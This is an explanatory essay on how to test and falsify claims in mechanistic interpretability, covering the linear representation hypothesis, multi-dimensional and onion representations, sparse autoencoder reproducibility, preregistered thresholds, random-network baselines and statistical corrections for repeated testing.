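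A single counterexample would refute the strong version if it claimed only that "all" features are directions. The words in brackets weaken the claim to the vast majority of features, so one counterexample is no longer enough. To refute the weaker claim, a researcher needs to count the features that are directions and the features that aren't, which requires a definition of a feature and a way to find features that aren't directions. Sparse autoencoders can't provide the second count because everything they find is a direction.

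Tacit representation, an idea Smith borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the strong version another way to avoid refutation. A system tacitly represents a rule when it behaves as if it followed the rule, although no part of it stands for the rule. A chess program might move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that represents how knights move. This would be consistent with the literal claim that all features are directions, because the knight's move would not be a feature. But it would contradict the more ambitious claim that a complete list of directions is enough to explain everything the network does. Smith thought that much research with sparse autoencoders assumed this second claim, even if few researchers would have defended it explicitly.

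He also separates the hypothesis from what he calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and a network might store one along a direction. The counter would not correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might find no pattern. The linear representation hypothesis could still be true of that network.

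### Days on a circle

Days of the week form a cycle, so they don't fit naturally on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for language model features that likewise need more than one dimension. A researcher can combine any two unrelated features and call the result two-dimensional, so they needed a criterion to rule out such cases. They count a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as separate breeds of dog might be.

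Days of the week on a circle don't split in this way. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Knowing that the first number is 0.62 narrows the day down to Tuesday or Sunday, so the two numbers aren't independent.

Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how much information one part gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it, and how many points can fall within a narrow band around zero. They grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye as circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Under another way of combining the scores, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th. Engels and colleagues accept that the degree of reducibility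 may be subjective, and the months group's drop from 28th to 105th suggests they are right.

The evidence from interventions is stronger. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
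| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tested points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the results implied that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

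Whether this refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on the definition of a feature. If a feature is something that can't be broken down into independent parts, the circle is one feature that needs two dimensions, and the claim that every feature is a single direction is false. But in 2020, Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a single number computed from the input. By that definition the circle is two features, a cosine and a sine, each with its own direction, and the formula holds exactly. Engels and colleagues themselves point out that one can always write a multi-dimensional feature as a sum of lower-dimensional ones.

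They reject only the claim that representations lie along one-dimensional lines. They still hold that a layer's activations are a sum of features, few of which are active at once, but propose that some of those features have several dimensions. They found few other interpretable examples, and say they don't know whether their method missed them or few exist.

### Olah's new definition

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded in the July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic. He wrote that the 2022 definition had confused two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now cared mainly about the second, which he expressed as two conditions:

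- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the network adds their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

Under this definition, a weekday circle can be linear. Each day lies on a ray that starts at the centre. Moving outwards along the ray means the same day more strongly, and turning to another angle means a different day. (Olah allows the centre to be somewhere other than zero.)

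The new definition still rules out two points on the same ray standing for different properties, and one feature changing the vector of another. If mentioning Tuesday shifted the activations by one vector in a text about Paris and by quite a different one in a text about Rome, the features would not be combining by addition. Olah also considered requiring that the network be able to read a feature's intensity with a linear function, up to some noise, but he was unsure how to state this condition or whether it belonged in the definition.

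The new definition is less precise in Popper's terms, since the weekday circle contradicts only the old one. Olah argues that little is lost, because he thinks most interpretability research could easily adapt to features with several dimensions. He thinks a failure of addition or scaling, however, would mean "it's back to the drawing board". He therefore identified in advance what would seriously damage the hypothesis.

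The change was also less of an afterthought than its timing suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* referred readers to an appendix on multi-dimensional features, which Olah says the group promised but failed to publish. This is evidence that the group had the problem in mind in 2022, although nobody can check which observations the appendix would have allowed.

Olah defends changing definitions in general. He recommends *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, on how productive it can be for definitions to evolve. He doubts that his own new definitions will last. Elhage and colleagues cited the same book in 2022 as a reason not to settle on a definition of a feature too early. That's reasonable advice for people who are still exploring, but it means a critic has to specify which year's definition her experiment tests.

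A continuous circle contains infinitely many rays, and Olah notes in passing that counting each one as a feature would give an infinite set of potential features. The claim that the vast majority of features are directions would then have no definite meaning. He suggests checking for continuity to decide whether something is one multi-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature, but he doesn't say what would follow if it didn't.

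### Layers of an onion

A month later, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, reported a network that seems to break the scaling condition. They studied gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store their memory in a single vector. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size learned the task, repeating 95 to 100 per cent of sequences exactly.

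Csordás and colleagues first proposed that the network stores the symbol at each position in its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for that position. They tested this with interchange interventions, using a trained rotation to find the subspaces. If the hypothesis is true, swapping the contents of one subspace between two sequences should change only the symbol at that position. When this prediction failed in the smaller networks, they proposed that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. That failed in the smallest networks too, so they examined how those networks control what enters their memory and made a third proposal. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the predicted sequence.

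| Neurons in the network | One symbol per subspace | Two symbols per subspace | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In an "onion representation", each position uses the same directions at a different scale. The number 3.7 stores two digits in a similar way. The 7 is scaled down to a tenth, and one recovers it by first subtracting the 3. To replace symbol A with symbol B at a given position, Csordás and colleagues subtracted a learned vector for A and added one for B, scaling both by a factor that depends on the position.

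The intervention works in networks of every size, including those where separate subspaces also work, so its success doesn't show that a network uses only the onion. The claim that the small networks use only the onion depends on the two linear hypotheses failing in them. The search method might have caused that failure, so Csordás and colleagues tried it on equally small networks that solved a copying task without receiving their own previous output at each step, and found linear subspaces in them.

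This result conflicts with the idea that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity, because a shorter vector here means that the symbol is in a different position, not that it is present more weakly. The formula from 2022 still roughly fits, since the network's memory is approximately a sum of symbol vectors, each multiplied by the factor for its position. But "A in second place" and "A in third place" then have the same direction, even though different features should have nearly perpendicular directions.

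| Version of the hypothesis | Weekday circle | Onion representation |
|---|---|---|
| Some features are directions | No conflict | No conflict |
| The vast majority of features are directions | Conflict only if such cases are common | Conflict only if such cases are common |
| Every feature has a single direction of its own | Conflict, if the circle is one feature | Conflict |
| Features add and scale, in any number of dimensions | No conflict | Conflict, if length may only mean intensity |

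The last condition matters because Olah doesn't say how to measure intensity. A defender of the hypothesis could call a symbol's position in the sequence a kind of intensity, and the onion representation would then count as linear.

Whether a counterexample refutes the hypothesis also depends on the hypothesis's scope. Smith's strong version concerns neural networks in general, so a recurrent network with 48 neurons is a fair counterexample. It is not a counterexample to the version described by Engels and colleagues, which covers only pretrained large language models. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks prefer separate subspaces when they have enough room for them. This claim is narrower than the original and can be tested, since it implies that the one-symbol intervention should start to fail if the same network has to remember much longer sequences.

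### Do sparse autoencoders agree with each other?

The claim that networks represent features as directions naturally suggests that there is a single correct list of features. The definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues preferred refers to properties that large networks *reliably* represent. Smith thought stronger versions of the hypothesis implied a set of true features on which a large, well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge, but in 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

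Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the expectation directly by training sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one feed-forward module in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. Several layers of three models showed the same pattern. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the activations, learned more consistent features than a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

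Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their result counts against the joint claim that one true list exists and that these autoencoders find it. Someone could still believe in the list and reject only the second part of the claim, and the differences between autoencoder designs give some reason to do so.

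She could also say that the true list is much longer than any dictionary, so each run finds a different part of it. In the July 2024 notes, Olah argued that the 13 million features Anthropic had found in Claude were only a small part of the total. They included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. Smith objects that such arguments are circular. Knowledge of a coffee shop implies a missing feature only if every piece of the model's knowledge needs its own direction.

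The claim that dictionaries draw on a longer list of features would be easier to test if it included an estimate of the list's length. If two dictionaries of 131,000 entries were random samples from one list, a 30 per cent overlap would imply about 440,000 features in total, or more if both runs favour common features. The overlap should then rise predictably as the dictionaries grow. Olah's version is harder to test because he adds that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find.

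Agreement between very large dictionaries would not be conclusive either. Smith repeats a point from Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that a dictionary with no limit on its size could learn one entry for each example in the data. Two such dictionaries would match perfectly but explain nothing. Smith also gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A large enough dictionary might instead have an entry for each of the nine coloured shapes, such as "red circle", and so would not show that the model combines colour with shape.

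### Rescue by a vaguer word

In the discussion of his essay, a reader asked what experiment could show whether the strong version is false, or true but with features that people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure that clearly does something in the network but doesn't fit the description in terms of directions would be strong counterevidence. He thought the weekday circles already showed that not all features are one-dimensional. He wrote that the strong version "does have the virtue of being strong", which makes it vulnerable to counterevidence.

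Smith defined a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model. People could defend the hypothesis by using a vaguer definition, which he called a common move. He added that people had often left the hypothesis itself fairly vague, which makes it quite difficult to disprove.

This criticism fits the 2022 paper better than it fits Olah's revision, which came out shortly before Smith's essay. Olah's two conditions are weaker than the original claim but no vaguer. They specify what should happen to the activations when two features occur together or one becomes stronger, and the onion networks show that a real network can violate at least one of them. The remaining vagueness is in the terms "feature" and "intensity", which the conditions leave undefined.

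Smith later found the phrase "could be wrong" in his title too imprecise. It is a safe thing to say about any hypothesis, since it is compatible with the hypothesis being true. He wrote that he had been hedging to avoid publishing an essay about why sparse autoencoders were doomed. In a later review, he decided that "is wrong" would have made a better title, at least for the version of the hypothesis that also requires each direction to have a meaning people can understand. He regretted not describing that version more explicitly. He considers the version without that requirement more defensible, though he remains sceptical of it. By the time of the review, he thought that far fewer researchers held the strong view, and that researchers valued sparse autoencoders more as tools for exploration than as a way to find a model's true variables.

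### Seven spokes

By 2026, researchers had described curved representations of many properties, including numbers, places and a model's own estimates. They often fit a smooth curve through a few measured points and assume that the points in between also mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this assumption on the weekday circle. Its experiments were, in effect, a thorough investigation of Olah's question about midnight on Tuesday.

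There was already some evidence that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moves a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next. Wurgaft and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that a model's answers change smoothly when one moves its activations around the circle. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results but explained them differently.

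In Llama-3.1-8B, they set layer 2 activations to evenly spaced points around the circle and observed the effect on later layers and the output. Both changed little near each day, then changed a lot over a short distance on the way to the next. The smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appears when the intervention is close to the output, at layer 28, where few layers remain to process it.

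They then inserted clock times into sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Almost all the variation due to the hour (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. To test whether the model uses these small shifts, Gupta and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

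The claim that the circle encodes the time of day was precise enough to test, and it failed in this experiment. The result doesn't refute Engels and colleagues' main claim, because they had said that their definition doesn't require continuity and had noticed that the circles they first found had nothing between neighbouring days.

Two further results bear on Olah's conditions, although Gupta and colleagues didn't set out to test them. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", uncertainty about the day moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle. Its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller when the two days were equally likely. The intensity-as-scaling condition predicts something like this, if confidence counts as intensity.

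The other result comes from nearly 50,000 short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the context mostly shifts the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. Composition as addition predicts a common shift, and the remaining scatter measures the prediction's error. Olah's condition doesn't specify a tolerance, so nobody can say whether 0.23 is too much.

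Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven. They also note that a substantial part of the step-like pattern, but not all of it, arises because the possible outputs include the names of the days. They leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

*The shape of beliefs* by Sarfati and colleagues (2026), which they cite, provides some evidence on a continuous property. It gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the activations followed a curved path as the average of the numbers changed. Steering along this path changed the model's estimate of the average with little effect on its estimate of the spread, while steering in a straight line between two points on the path also increased the estimated spread. Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activations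 for each combination of average and spread by adding the separate effects of the two, and the predictions became worse the further both were from their starting values. This contradicts composition as addition if the average and the spread are two features, but not if they are one feature with two dimensions.

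## Predictions fixed in advance and comparisons with random networks

Gupta and colleagues could measure how far the weekday activations departed from simple addition, but nobody had decided beforehand how large a departure would count against the hypothesis. Researchers who preregister a study record their prediction, their method and the result that would count as failure before they collect the data, so they can't adjust any of these to suit the outcome. Psychologists took up the practice because false positives were widespread in their published work. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability still has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments.

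### A blind test on 300 networks

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register the exact rule for making it. Only then generate the test data, and try the rule on networks that played no part in designing it.
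2. **Intervene.** Edit the weights or fix the activations that supposedly make up the mechanism. Check how the effect grows with the size of the change, and control for other explanations.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds in conditions unlike the original ones, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep their memory in a vector **h**. After each symbol, the network updates this vector:

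**h**_new = tanh(*W***h**_old + **u**)

Here *W* is a matrix of weights, **u** depends on the symbol just read, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. The claimed mechanism is a set of "input-invariant dimensions", presumably entries of **h** that stay nearly the same whichever symbol comes next. An entry can do this because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. If one symbol brings an entry's total to 3 and another brings it to 4, the entry becomes 0.995 or 0.999, whereas totals of 0 and 1 would give 0 or 0.76.

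Such entries could serve as a permanent record. Suppose a network has to report whether a sequence contains "ab". Once "ab" has appeared, the answer stays yes whatever follows, so some part of the memory must keep that record through every later symbol. In a related paper, *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud proves that one kind of guarantee that a network will work on longer sequences is possible only for tasks with a permanent "yes" state like this one.

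The registered rule gave each of 300 new networks a score. In 97 per cent of possible pairs of a network with the predicted property and one without it, the network with the property scored higher; chance would give 50 per cent. Bugaud had also registered a cut-off score, chosen to make positive predictions as reliable as possible. At that cut-off, 97.8 per cent of the positive predictions were right, and the rule found 92.0 per cent of the networks with the property. If half of the 300 networks had it, this would mean about 138 detections, 12 misses and 3 false alarms. But if nearly all of them had it, predicting it for every network would be right almost as often as the rule was. The 97 per cent figure for pairs does not depend on how common the property is, so it is better evidence that the prediction was risky.

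Editing the weights behind the mechanism broke it in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud gives p-values below 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁷¹ for these results, which rule out chance but not other explanations. As with ROME's edits, the 393 successes need to be compared with similar edits elsewhere in the network, so their value depends on the quality of those controls. The 160 successes are easier to interpret. If the tests were independent, the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.9 per cent.

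Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds registered in advance. Reporting the failures lets readers see how many hypotheses were tested to find the two that passed. It also shows that the thresholds were strict enough to reject some hypotheses, though not whether those 13 were plausible to begin with.

This procedure is hard to apply to large models because it tests claims about populations of networks, and training a frontier language model 300 times is impractical. A claim such as the one about name movers in GPT-2 small concerns a single network. Researchers could test it blind on fresh prompts, but a success would apply only to that network. The mechanism may also not extend to many other network designs or tasks. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, which studies similar guarantees, could certify only 1 of 20 networks of one gated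 design and none of 20 of another. On tasks without a permanent state, the training recipe derived from the guarantee produced no successful networks, whereas ordinary training succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

### Four numerical bars

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a sceptic cannot tell from a statement such as "this head is an induction head" whether the researcher found the mechanism or "fit a story to noise". McCann therefore set four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights. It read sequences of three kinds of bracket and reported each bracket's type, the depth of nesting, and whether the sequence was still valid. McCann's explanation was a specification that assigned a role to each part of the network. The last row of the table combines two thresholds, one for replacing a component's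 activation and one for ablating it.

| What the bar compares | Threshold | Original network | Other networks trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the network and of the algorithm (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Not part of this comparison |
| Weights, after the best alignment (largest squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Predicted and measured effects of changing one component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Above 0.9995 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

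The output bar was the only serious test on the original network, and the explanation failed it. The miss was tiny in practical terms, since a divergence of 0.000174 means that the network typically gave the right answer a probability of 0.99983, and the bar required 0.99990. Without the bar, McCann could have written that the algorithm "closely matches" the network, which is true, and readers would not have known about the shortfall. McCann argues that a claim that misses a registered bar therefore "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". A researcher may still propose the weaker claim, but she has to report that the stronger one failed.

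McCann explains that the other results on the original network are not tests. The weights match because the specification consists of the network's own weights, rewritten and labelled. McCann had planned to predict the effect of ablating each component by using a slope, meaning how fast the output changes when the component's activation changes slightly. This worked badly in the trained networks, with correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five of them. McCann then switched to adding up slopes at 32 points between the component's average activation and its actual one. Mathematically, that sum equals the effect of the ablation except for rounding, which is why the correlations are above 0.9995.

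The threshold stayed at 0.99, but the test became impossible to fail. McCann calls a change to the training penalty the project's only deviation from its plan, but the project also changed how it predicted effects and built the specification from trained weights instead of compiling it from a program. A plan therefore has to fix both the threshold and how researchers will derive the prediction, and someone should check that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

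The specification missed the thresholds when McCann compared it with other networks trained on the same task. The weights differed by about 500 times the permitted amount, and the predicted effects correlated only moderately with the measured ones. McCann then hypothesized that the networks compute the same function in coordinates that are randomly rotated relative to one another, which is a more specific claim than that they are "broadly similar". The new hypothesis gives up the claim that the weights match but adds a prediction that a single rotation will make tools built for one network work on another.

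McCann compared nine Pythia-70m language models that differed only in their random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess, although the usual comparison of dictionary entries had matched 98 per cent of them. With a fitted rotation between the two models' activations, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on the model it was trained on. The distance between a random rotation in *d* dimensions and no rotation is about √(2*d*), which is 32 for the 512 dimensions here, and the fitted rotations were within 0.1 per cent of that distance.

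A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable quantities, so it would be useful to know how well a fitted rotation aligns a trained model with one that has random weights. McCann says the hypothesis still needs testing on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

Both studies are recent, and each has a single author. No independent replication of Bugaud's study seems to have appeared. McCann supplies the files needed to reproduce the numbers, but using them would check the calculations, not whether newly trained networks behave the same way. Both sets of results remain provisional until other researchers train their own networks and repeat the tests.

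### What random networks can pass

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds the same thing in it as in a trained network, the finding can't be evidence of something training produced. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this comparison to the highlighted images that Leavitt and Morcos distrusted, and some still looked plausible with random weights. These images may only show the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the weights are.

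Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found apparently interpretable features. One likely reason is that the text already has structure. Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, so a feature could respond only to "Paris" even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. A consistent set of examples that activate a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it, though this result does not show that the features found in trained models are spurious.

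*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study of 2009. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has its own versions of this result and proposes a general test for them:

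1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network *B* times, apply the same method each time, and count how often the score is at least *T*. Call this count *k*.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 100 random networks reaches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/101, or just under 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

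The test changed the interpretation of several probing results. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable at the usual 5 per cent level from the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT, which means that for each layer at least 5 of the random networks did as well as the trained one. The gap did widen in later layers, so the result does not prove that training added nothing. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

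A third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m. The token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. Because the researchers randomised only the layers and kept the trained token vectors, the comparison shows how much location information the layers add, not whether the model learned geography. The model could also have learned geography in its token vectors during training. A different comparison, shuffling the labels, shows how well a probe can do by memorising.

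A precise prediction can still be weak evidence for a hypothesis if random networks often satisfy it too. Suppose a researcher predicts that a probe on layer 6 will classify sentiment with an accuracy between 71 and 73 per cent, and takes success as evidence that training taught layer 6 to compute sentiment. The measured accuracy is 72 per cent. Suppose also that the hypothesis gives a result in that interval a probability of 90 per cent, but random networks land there 85 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began with even odds should raise her confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. The test is not severe in Mayo's sense, because the prediction would probably have succeeded even if the hypothesis were false. If random networks landed in the interval only 5 per cent of the time, the same result would raise her confidence to 95 per cent.

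The narrower claim that sentiment can be read from layer 6 is still true, but it is also true of the random networks. *The Dead Salmons* treats this as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, because finding information in a layer doesn't show that the network computed it there.

Beating random networks is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* also acknowledges. It can show that training made a difference but not which explanation of the difference is right. In one of the paper's examples, a system copies its input to two components, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A* and a circuit with only *B* both reproduce the output perfectly, and they are the same size, so choosing the smaller explanation doesn't help. If *A* is set to 1 when the input is 0, however, the system outputs 1 while the circuit with only *B* still predicts 0. The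 equivalent change to *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*, which leaves only an explanation that includes both components.

Unlike Bugaud's procedure, this one is practical for large models because it requires no training. Researchers can randomise one block of layers, or randomly rotate its activations, using about as much compute as running the model once. Lan and colleagues list the absence of such checks among the field's common pitfalls.

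### Many attempts, one report

Comparisons with random networks also produce false positives if researchers make enough of them. *The Dead Salmons* correlates many summaries of a random BERT's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences, and some of the correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about 10 such correlations in 200. Running many tests without correcting for their number also made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity in an fMRI study, and standard corrections for multiple comparisons address this error.

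If 15 false hypotheses each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass 54 per cent of the time, and at least two will pass 17 per cent of the time. Two of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses passed. With thresholds that lenient, the two passes would prove little by themselves, but luck is a poor explanation for the high scores on the 300 fresh networks.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. With 15 hypotheses, each needs a *p* of at most 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. In the test from *The Dead Salmons*, *p* can't fall below 1/(*B* + 1) with *B* random networks, so a researcher would need at least 299 of them instead of the 19 needed for one hypothesis. Alternatively, she can choose the best of the 15 hypotheses on one set of data and test only that one on new data, without a correction.

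Either remedy depends on an honest count of attempts or on really new data. If a researcher tries every combination of 15 layers, 4 probes and 3 datasets and publishes only the best, a reader can't correct for the other 179 without knowing about them. A registered plan shows at least the attempts the researcher intended to make. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into papers, so that failed attempts would be publicly recorded.

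### Stopping when the result looks good

Even a single hypothesis can get many chances to pass if researchers check the results as they come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers look at the score after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and decide each time whether to stop. An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if they had chosen the number of interventions beforehand. If they keep checking until the average passes the target, each check gives it another chance to pass by luck.

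Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with a stated probability, however often one looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the ordinary interval after *n* interventions extends this far on either side of the average:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

A simple confidence sequence divides the permitted probability of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. The *n*th point gets a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²), which replaces δ in the formula at that point. The shares add up to δ.

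Suppose a researcher wants to show that a circuit agrees with the model on at least 90 per cent of swaps, and it has agreed on 95 per cent of the first 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the ordinary interval is 4.3 percentage points either way, so the lower limit is 90.7 per cent. That is enough if she planned on 1,000 swaps from the start. If she has been watching the score and could have stopped at any time, the interval is 9.5 points either way and the lower limit is 85.5 per cent. At the same rate of agreement, she would need about 4,200 swaps to raise that limit to 90 per cent. Asiaee also uses a more elaborate sequence that narrows faster when the scores vary little, and reports that it cut the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

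A researcher looking for counterexamples will want to test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, but her raw failure rate will then be a poor estimate of how common failures are. Suppose a circuit fails on every swap of one rare kind, which makes up 1 per cent of the intended population, and on no others. If half of her tests are of that kind, the raw failure rate is 50 per cent. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by that kind of swap's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The rare swaps get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate becomes 1 per cent.

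The researcher therefore has to specify the population, which makes the scope of her claim explicit. In one of Asiaee's examples, an explanation has several variables, and every test swaps each variable with a fixed probability. A high score at a probability of 0.1 shows that the explanation survives mild disturbances. The same score at 0.5 would support a stronger claim, because the disturbances are much more severe. Asiaee applied the method to image classifiers and to circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. It certified some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

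A confidence sequence stays valid when a researcher checks the results for one claim repeatedly, but it doesn't correct for running the test on 15 circuits and reporting the best. Asiaee treats that selection as a separate problem that needs its own correction. A confidence sequence also can't make an uninformative score informative. With enough swaps, it would certify the high scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained from random networks.

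## Which hedges make a hypothesis untestable

As McCann pointed out, a threshold registered in advance stops a researcher from quietly weakening her claim. She may still weaken it openly or hedge it from the start, and often she should, because "this head mostly copies names" may be true of a network where "this head copies names" is false. But some hedged claims can't be falsified, and the wording often doesn't show which ones.

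Researchers in the cases so far hedged in five ways.

| Kind of hedge | Typical wording | The claim still forbids something if | It forbids next to nothing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | "The network partly uses this algorithm" | It gives a minimum that a false account would miss | Any effect above zero counts |
| Scope | "On these prompts" | Anyone can tell which prompts belong before running the model | Prompts belong only if the claim holds for them |
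| Exceptions | "Unless other heads compensate" | It names the heads, or a way to find them that doesn't rely on the failure | Any failure counts as proof of compensation |
| Existence | "Some features are directions" | Researchers can check every candidate, or it specifies how many or where | The search can always continue |
| Definition | "Feature" takes on a new meaning | The new meaning excludes some results and stays fixed for the next test | The meaning changes with each counterexample |

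### Degree, scope and existence

Saying that a network "partly" follows an algorithm, without giving a number, rules out only the possibility that it doesn't follow the algorithm at all. Even "at least half of this network's behaviour follows the Clock" would have passed on Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, which uses a different algorithm, because the Clock formula explained 75 per cent of the variance. A minimum is useful only if it is higher than the score a false account would get, which researchers can measure by scoring an account they know is false.

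It also matters what the percentage measures. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer also match. The 87 per cent for the indirect object circuit is a behavioural figure, so it doesn't show how much of the proposed mechanism is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by comparison with a model's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the computation it learned, and argue that each model has only one. This uniqueness claim is hard to reconcile with the XOR networks in which Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that passed every test.

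Restricting a hypothesis's scope leaves it testable if the restriction doesn't depend on the result. For example, Chan and colleagues restricted their hypothesis about induction heads to a fixed list of tokens. Restricting it to "prompts where the model relies on induction" would have been circular, because any prompt on which the heads did something else would be excluded.

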